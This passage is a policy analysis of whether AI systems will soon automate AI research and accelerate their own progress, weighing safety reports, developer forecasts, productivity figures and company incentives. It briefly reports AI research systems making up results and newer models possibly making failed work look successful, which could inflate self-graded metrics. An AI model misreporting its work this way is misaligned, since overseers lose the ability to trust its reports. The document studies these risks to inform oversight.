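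The public would lose much less under a waiting period, because it would restrict a new model's use in AI research without restricting doctors' or scientists' access to it. The main drawback would be slower progress later, and possibly a smaller American lead over China. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

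### Whether a speed limit is enough

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan would let the most dangerous work continue. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said the industry could still get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Gould and Bostock's estimate supports his criticism as it applies to the waiting period. Amodei's other proposals might do more, particularly the safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further, though their effect would depend on how strict they were.

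Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could set such limits properly. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing to take the same risks.

This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, and the Sanders and Casar bill has the same problem. After the pause, the new department would also have to decide which advanced systems were safe enough to build, and to recognise a superintelligence before a company finished training it.

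## What international scientific assessments concluded

Legislators choosing between disclosure, waiting periods and bans could consult two international scientific assessments. Yoshua Bengio chairs the older one, the International AI Safety Report, and co-chairs the United Nations panel that produced the other. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report said that too few people had studied how AI affects the speed of AI research. In February 2026 it still described the evidence as mixed, and said that by 2030 progress could stall, accelerate dramatically or do anything in between.

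### January 2025: too little research

Governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to speed up AI development, for example to write code and choose training data, and that the effects on the pace of progress were "understudied".

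Their best evidence was a 2024 experiment by Wijk and colleagues, in which AI agents and highly skilled engineers worked on the same open-ended problems in AI research engineering. The agents did better with two hours or less, and the engineers did better with eight hours or more. The experts considered the result important because engineering takes up more time in AI research than any other activity. But the experiment did not test whether an agent could decide which problems were worth working on.

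The assessments concluded that AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years, and that evidence and expert opinion supported each possibility. Much of the disagreement was about whether developers could reach human-level AI by using more computing power and data and refining existing methods. Optimists pointed out that this approach had already overcome many limitations of early language models, which could rarely write a coherent paragraph. Sceptics replied that models still relied partly on memorisation and lacked causal reasoning, so further progress might require major new ideas. If the sceptics are right, AI systems might do most of the routine work of AI research but still be unable to produce those ideas.

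The report was out of date before it appeared, because the experts stopped taking new evidence on December 5, 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were far better than any before. In a note added just before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought was out of reach. He added that the results made it more important to understand how developers' own use of AI affects the speed of development.

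### The updates and the second report

In October 2025 the team published a shorter update because, as Bengio explained in the foreword, the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mentioned AI's contribution to AI research only in passing. It described AI systems as useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists". One evaluation it cited found that an autonomous research system wrote shallow literature reviews, failed at many of its experiments and occasionally made up results.

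OpenAI announced its plans for a research intern and an automated researcher that same month. The next update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November but covered safeguards and risk management, not automated research. The team did not return to the subject until February 2026.

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reported that experts disagreed about whether automating research could dramatically speed up AI progress. It cited a pilot survey that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. The superforecasters' median apparently rose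 to 18 percent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

Fitting six years of progress into two would triple the pace, which is well short of an intelligence explosion. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the chance of one, but a one in five chance of progress three times as fast is still large enough to matter for government planning.

Bengio and colleagues also gave reasons for doubt. Real researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, which benchmarks mostly leave out. It can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm works, partly because, as the first edition explained, some improvements have a much larger effect in big training runs, so small experiments can miss them. But if each advance makes the next one come faster, "decades of progress could happen in years". The team did not know how much human oversight the process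 would need, or whether slow, large experiments would hold it back.

The 2026 report called the evidence so far "mixed" because agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but not at eight-hour ones. This finding appears to come from the experiment by Wijk and colleagues discussed earlier. If so, the report's main experimental evidence on automated research came from models released in 2024.

### Four scenarios for 2030

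For the 2026 edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, worked out four ways AI could develop by 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What would lead to it | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Current methods reach fundamental limits, or investment drops | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
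| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant but is poor at learning new skills | Developers make smaller gains with existing methods and only partly fix their weaknesses | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level human direction | Training runs keep growing and algorithms keep improving | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
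| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | Major breakthroughs, and AI coding assistants that contribute more and more to AI development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Only the fourth scenario is explained partly by AI's contribution to its own development. OpenAI's automated researcher would belong in that scenario if it were fully autonomous, but it could fit the third if it worked under human supervision.

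The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that events since January 2025 had largely matched the rapid progress described in the first edition. Yet the range of possibilities had not narrowed, and it now explicitly included a plateau. This is defensible, because one year of rapid progress doesn't guarantee another five. But a legislator who read both editions would have learned much more about what AI could already do than about how fast it would improve.

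### Who decides what goes in

The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the report, and the institute now called the AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each participating country nominates a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

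If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. A single government therefore can't remove a finding it dislikes, which is an advantage in a report about companies that some governments want to promote. The drawback is that a government can nominate a panel member without accepting the report's conclusions. The rules also forbid policy recommendations.

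The United States may have withdrawn from the panel. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was its member for the first edition, but the 2026 edition's list of 29 countries that nominated members includes China and not the United States, though the list may be incomplete. If it did withdraw, the government with the most power over frontier developers no longer had a representative on the panel.

The rules allow sources that have not gone through peer review, because the field moves so fast. The writers of the first edition still looked for certain signs of quality:

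- an original contribution that takes account of existing research
- a fair discussion of possible objections
- a clear description of methods and their limitations
- influence among scientists

A company's announcement that AI writes most of its code would do badly on several of these tests even if it were true, because outsiders cannot check how the company counted. Strict standards keep marketing out of the report but can also exclude the earliest signs of a real change.

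The main text of the International AI Safety Report describes scientific disagreements, usually without saying how many experts are on each side. For example, the report said that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A reader cannot tell whether the experts were evenly divided or a few held an unusual view. The survey figures in the second edition are more informative, even though they come from a pilot study.

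The 2026 writing group included Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies intelligence explosions, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who is well known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. Including both makes the report more credible and probably broadens its conclusions.

### Why the reports fall behind

Suppose a model starts designing useful experiments inside a company in January. The company releases the model in April, and outside researchers test it over the summer and publish their results in October. If the report's evidence cutoff is in December and it comes out in February, governments will read about the change 13 months after it happened, when the company may already have built several better models.

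Short updates can reduce the delay between the writers' deadline and publication, but they cannot make companies release models sooner or give outside researchers access to models that companies use only internally.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI might handle software projects lasting days by the end of the decade if the trend in the length of tasks it could complete continued. Four months later, Anthropic expected its systems to handle tasks that take days within the year. The forecasts may differ partly because the report's projection required AI to succeed 80 percent of the time. The report also used only evidence published before December 2025, and several companies released much more capable models in the following months.

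### How much the reports rely on the developers

The report marks with an asterisk any source published by an AI company, and any preprint if at least half its authors work for one. Some of the report's claims depend heavily on these sources. The November 2025 update stated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The sources were the companies' own documents. The update also reported that attackers who had ten tries could still get past models' defences about half the time, a figure that also came from developers.

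The reports depend much less on developers when they discuss automated research. In the first edition, four of the 14 sources in the passage on using AI to develop AI have an asterisk. In the second edition, the main passage on the subject cites only the pilot survey and the research engineering test, and neither has an asterisk.

The experts did more than repeat the companies' claims about automated research, but they could not use the most relevant evidence, which was in company records. The International AI Safety Report acknowledged an "information gap" separating AI companies from governments and outside researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the second edition before publication. The companies could have offered data then on how far they had automated their research, but the review process did not require it.

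### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will serve for three years and report annually. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to a UN briefing transcript.

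The panel published *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on July 1. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the report was written by people from all five of the UN's regional groups. The panel has a broad job, covering the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Bengio's other team had narrowed its report that year to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, so automated research fits more naturally into that older report.

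UN officials emphasised other subjects when they presented the panel's findings. In a statement published by the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that AI could displace workers and leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". António Guterres, the secretary-general, urged leaders to act without delay, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising". The rules for the first International AI Safety Report did not allow its authors to make political appeals of this kind.

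One of the panel's findings does apply to automated research. Developers carry out many safety assessments of their own technology, and the panel saw a need for stronger independent evaluation, according to *AI explained*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). That supports the case for outside auditors, whether or not AI research will soon be automated.

The panel has also faced questions about its independence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* recommends that it publish an itemised list of each member's interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps such declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Public disclosure seems the better choice for a panel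 that includes people from companies, because some of them may have to judge claims from which they could profit. Disclosure would help readers decide how closely to check those members' judgements, though it would not show whether the judgements were right.

Because Bengio had a role in both assessments, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them, though he is only one of 40 members of the UN panel. The European Commission also named him as one of four experts when it had to justify von der Leyen's forecast. A minister who came across his views in all three places might think that three institutions had reached the same conclusion separately.

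### The developers at the Security Council

The UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025. Guterres warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and said that decisions about nuclear weapons "must rest with humans", according to the United Nations. These concerns are mostly about how governments and armed groups might use AI.

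When Altman and Amodei briefed the council in September 2026, they had seen evidence from inside their companies that no international panel had seen. The latest International AI Safety Report covered evidence only up to December 2025, so diplomats could not use it to check Amodei's recent claim that progress had sped up since the summer.

### Too cautious or too speculative

A critic who wants faster action could say that the International AI Safety Report is too cautious to be useful. The report allows for both a plateau and human-level AI by 2030, so almost nothing that happens by then could prove it wrong. The critic could add that it doesn't help legislators choose between the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries and the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed.

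Bengio and colleagues can fairly reply that choosing between laws is not their job. A wide range is also useful to a government that might otherwise plan around a single date, as von der Leyen seemed to. They wrote the report to help with what they call the evidence dilemma: governments that act early may adopt bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. They suggest watching how well AI does on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear.

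However, the assessments do not specify what result should make a government change its mind. They could do this without recommending a policy, by explaining which observations would make each scenario more or less likely. For example, the pilot survey shows how much forecasters would raise their estimates of rapid progress if an AI system could beat people at month-long research projects. A legislator could write a law that takes effect when auditors confirm that such a system exists.

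The opposite criticism is that the report lends official authority to speculation. It gives the scenario in which AI surpasses people about as much space as the others and carries the names of experts from around the world, so readers may assume that their governments consider that scenario likely. The evidence that AI would speed up its own development was also thin in February 2026, and came mostly from short engineering tasks and a small survey.

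Bengio and colleagues wrote that including a risk in the report did not mean that it was likely or that it required action, and they gave equal attention to the possibility that progress would stall. Leaving out acceleration would have looked like a serious mistake by November, when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had probably sped up. METR's study is the kind of evidence from inside a company that the experts lacked when they wrote both editions, though it does not show that AI will match people at all cognitive work by 2030.

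## How well the developers' claims have held up

Developers have made claims about automation (the share of AI research that AI systems do) and acceleration (how much faster AI improves as a result). Their claims about automation have held up fairly well, although some of the predicted dates were too early and the developers mostly assessed the claims themselves. The evidence for acceleration is weaker and partly contradictory.

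### Three forecasts with dates

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which meant by September at the latest. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. That share had been rising, so it was very probably lower in September 2025, and most companies use AI less than Anthropic does. The Decoder reported the share as over 90 percent in a headline, but Anthropic did not claim that much in its text.

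Amodei was therefore wrong about the date. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected it to stay small was much less accurate than he was.

Redwood Research judged Amodei's prediction about AI-written code by what programmers committed to the relevant repositories. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of that code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Even if Amodei's percentage was right, governments could have learned little from it about the speed of research.

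OpenAI judged its own success in building a research intern by September 2026. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

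That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since the intern works under human direction, but the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the intern can have. It also covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is longer than a task of four to eight hours. OpenAI probably met its target, but the target was loose and no outsider checked the result.

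OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who kept four agents running for a little over six hours would produce the same figure, even if none of the agents' work was useful.

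Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that is still a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the forecast testable and gave reasons for scepticism. The hardest condition to meet is that the system match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. No public model clearly does, and in June Anthropic described large gaps in Claude's judgement.

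Jack Clark's more recent estimate also fits poorly with the forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he gave a 60 percent chance that AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. A system with a Nobel winner's ability in computer science and engineering should be able to do much of that work, so Clark's odds would probably be higher if Anthropic's leaders still firmly expected such a system by early 2027. The forecast will probably fail unless Anthropic has a far better model than it has described.

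### What the productivity figures measure

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested several reasons why:

- AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing.
- AI may greatly speed up the writing of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, and such code may be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.
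- Researchers may write code that does nothing for their research because they enjoy working with AI.

Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If each of the 700 extra lines is worth a tenth as much as one of the original 100, the value of the engineer's output has risen by only 70 percent.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Self-reports are not very reliable, and a 2025 experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

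The automation index behind Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August comes closer to measuring research. It counts work that Claude "led", which the Los Angeles Times explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt. By that definition, the index could include projects that a person chose.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. If Claude tends to mistake plausible results for correct ones, both measures will be too high. A constant bias could not easily explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months, but newer models may be better at making failed work look successful, which would also exaggerate the trend. An outside auditor could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

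### Tests of research ability

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results are strong evidence that AI can beat people at research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic way to check the answer.

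Anthropic tested judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51 percent of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Models are clearly improving at this, but Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so the scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

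In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

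Evidence from outside the companies is also mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly and another that found weaknesses in its research taste and execution.

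METR's time horizon has been the most influential independent measure. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours two years later. METR could estimate only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it did not have enough longer tasks, and it considers measurements above that level unreliable. Such measurements no longer show how fast models are improving, though they are not evidence of a slowdown.

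People also disagree about the trend before that point. The Institute for Progress says the horizon doubled about every seven months, Anthropic says every four, and Chan and colleagues say about every three since 2024. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach about six weeks of work by July 2028 if it doubled every seven months, about ten months of work if it doubled every four, and about four years of work if it doubled every three. Even a correct forecast would apply mainly to tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success, which are easier to test than the rest of a researcher's job.

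Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. The sample was very small for such an important judgement, and none of the respondents was independent of the company.

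### Whether AI is improving faster

Epoch AI, a research group, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch found the index began rising faster in early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so automated research is unlikely to have caused the speed-up. As of August 2026, Epoch's results showed no further speed-up, according to the Institute for Progress.

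By contrast, progress on Anthropic's own version of the index was 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast after Mythos Preview as before, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The figure depends on where one starts the new trend. But the model apparently belonged to a new, larger class, so the jump could be a one-off gain from more computing power. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally.

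Epoch's flat trend and METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before could both be right. Epoch tracks the best models from any company, while METR studied one company's progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, which would not affect Epoch's trend. Epoch's data also ended in August, too early to show any speed-up that autumn.

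In the document that accompanied Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic put AI's overall speedup of its research and development at "well short of" two times. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain its staff reported.

Other researchers think progress would double with a much smaller gain in employee productivity than Anthropic estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary gain at about 5 times and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. METR's July note gives a guess of 3.5. If Anthropic's employees really had become four times as productive, the company's progress would already have doubled according to METR's estimate, but barely changed according to Anthropic's. More precise surveys of employees would not settle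 this, because the disagreement is over how much a given productivity gain speeds up research as a whole.

Even when staff work much faster, research may speed up less because other parts of the process hold it back. If writing code takes half of a project's time, AI that wrote the code instantly would only make the project go twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI warned that progress would probably rise more slowly than its figures for agent use, and named computing power as another limit.

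### When automation would feed on itself

Chan and colleagues use r, the returns to research effort, to describe what would happen if AI did all the research. They model the quality of AI software, A, with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

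They define r as λ divided by β. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, this is the same as 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months, the next two would take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months |
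| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |

Research is completely automated in every row, yet progress slows in the first and accelerates in the last three. How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r, because a higher λ makes the effect stronger. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

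The averages come from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are highly uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, in one case as low as 0.38. The historical data therefore don't show whether full automation would make progress speed up or slow down.

The biggest complication is that the estimates come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on the extra computing power. If so, r would be lower when computing power grew slowly. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher than estimated.

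Experiments could also come to need more compute. If researchers must test ideas at a scale that grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause explosive progress. More efficient software would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, but developers would use the freed compute to train larger models, and experiments would have to grow with them. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, though nobody yet knows how far this approach can be extended.

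Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is today, while people still do part of the work. They ask whether better AI could make progress accelerate without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve with more research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, which is nearly unknown
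- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index

The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point on Epoch's index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

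Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and made them four times as productive by the time models had gained 16 points. Engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold throughout that period. The real gap was probably wider, since the fourfold figure is probably too high.

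This is the best published estimate of whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, and it suggests that progress has not reached that point. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, which could hide a recent increase. If AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. They also note that OpenAI increased the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents a hundredfold in six months.

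The estimate is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because progress that depends partly on extra chips would slow once the company stopped adding them.

Forecasters do not resolve the uncertainty. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the typical forecaster thought a tripling of the pace unlikely. This appears to be the same survey as the one in the International AI Safety Report, so the two sources may not be separate evidence on this point. It also predates nearly all the evidence from 2026. A simple METR model predicts that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, according to the Institute for Progress. Even if this forecast about automation came true, it would not settle the question of acceleration.

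### What evidence would separate the views

In July 2025 CSET held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off. In *When AI Builds AI*, its January 2026 report on the workshop, CSET describes four ways that automation could develop. Its suggested indicators imply different things to look for in each case:

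| Possible course | What happens | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. | Training efficiency improves faster and faster, even with little growth in computing power. |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating. | The share of work done by AI rises while efficiency improves no faster. |
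| Bottleneck | AI does some tasks quickly, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress. | People spend their time on the same few tasks, and AI does not get much better at them. |
| Expanding work | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. | Researchers' jobs change, but companies need them as much as before. |

Much of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with a bottleneck in planning and review. Little of what OpenAI's agents produced in August was high-level planning, and Anthropic's staff were still struggling to review all of Claude's code. But both companies were early in automating their research, and AI may soon take over these tasks too. Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that AI's research judgement is improving, though it does not show how far it will improve.

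CSET warned that new data might not end the argument because each side can explain away unwelcome results. People who expect rapid progress can call a weakness temporary, and people who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks. Both explanations have sometimes been right. To make the disagreement testable, each side would have to say in advance which task AI will or will not be able to do, and by when.

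There may be little direct evidence that AI research can be fully automated until shortly before it happens. CSET ranks research work from software engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting strategy at the top. AI would have to master ideas and strategy before it could run research alone, but CSET knew of no benchmarks for either. It suggests watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. According to Anthropic's evidence, models went from helping with experiments to beating skilled people at some of them in under a year.

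To find out whether a shortage of researchers or of computing power is holding research back, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of each to their research teams and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. Their answers would be rough but would cost very little to collect.

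## How much to discount claims from developers with a stake in them

Officials trying to judge how soon AI will automate AI research have few measurements that the developers did not make themselves. Most of the other evidence is statements by the companies and their staff, who have a large financial stake in the answer.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Predicting that AI research will soon be automated helps a company raise money, and Anthropic needed a lot of it. By November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)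 puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was not about to run out of money, but its plans make sense only if demand for AI keeps growing quickly.

The prospect of self-improvement was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus published on October 26, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's core business plan was to achieve recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. An investor who thought self-improvement was decades away would have had much less reason to buy the shares.

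Predicting early dates also helps developers recruit, because many researchers want to work where they think a historic advance is near. Staff who own shares gain from high expectations too. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Short timelines also make requests to government sound more urgent, as in Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House.

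A company might also want strict safety rules because its smaller rivals could not afford to follow them, and legislators are more likely to impose such rules if they think the danger is close.

But developers also have reasons to understate. Anthropic listed "sweeping regulatory responses" among the threats to its business in the prospectus, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its warnings could also hurt it in court, because a plaintiff who has to prove that a company knew of a danger could cite an essay in which its chief executive described it. Advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A company that really was close to automating its research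 might also want to hide this from competitors.

The likely direction of bias in a developer's claim depends on whom the company is addressing and what it wants from them, so an official can't assume that every claim is too high.

### Whether the interests show

The timing of some claims looks suspicious. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. OpenAI disclosed its own confidential filing about a week after Anthropic's (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In the autumn, soon after announcing its research intern, OpenAI was trying to close a funding round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to TechCentral.ie's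 *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

This timing is weak evidence that the companies shaped their claims to suit investors. Both raise money so often that almost any announcement would fall near a funding round. OpenAI had also set the target date for its intern a year earlier, when it could hardly have known that it would be competing with Anthropic for investors that month. American securities law also limits how a company may promote itself while preparing to sell shares, so a dramatic forecast in June carried some legal risk.

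Officials can learn more by comparing what a company tells different audiences. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents in which OpenAI had argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. A company can consistently want licences for future models and light duties on its existing ones. Still, an official who heard only the testimony would have been misled about what OpenAI wanted from regulators.

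Lobbying records are less informative than these documents. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, but one cannot tell from such totals what the lobbyists said about automated research.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials pay attention to, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals. That counts somewhat against the theory that developers talk about danger to burden their rivals with regulation. The study records expert opinion,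 so it cannot show how often capture happens.

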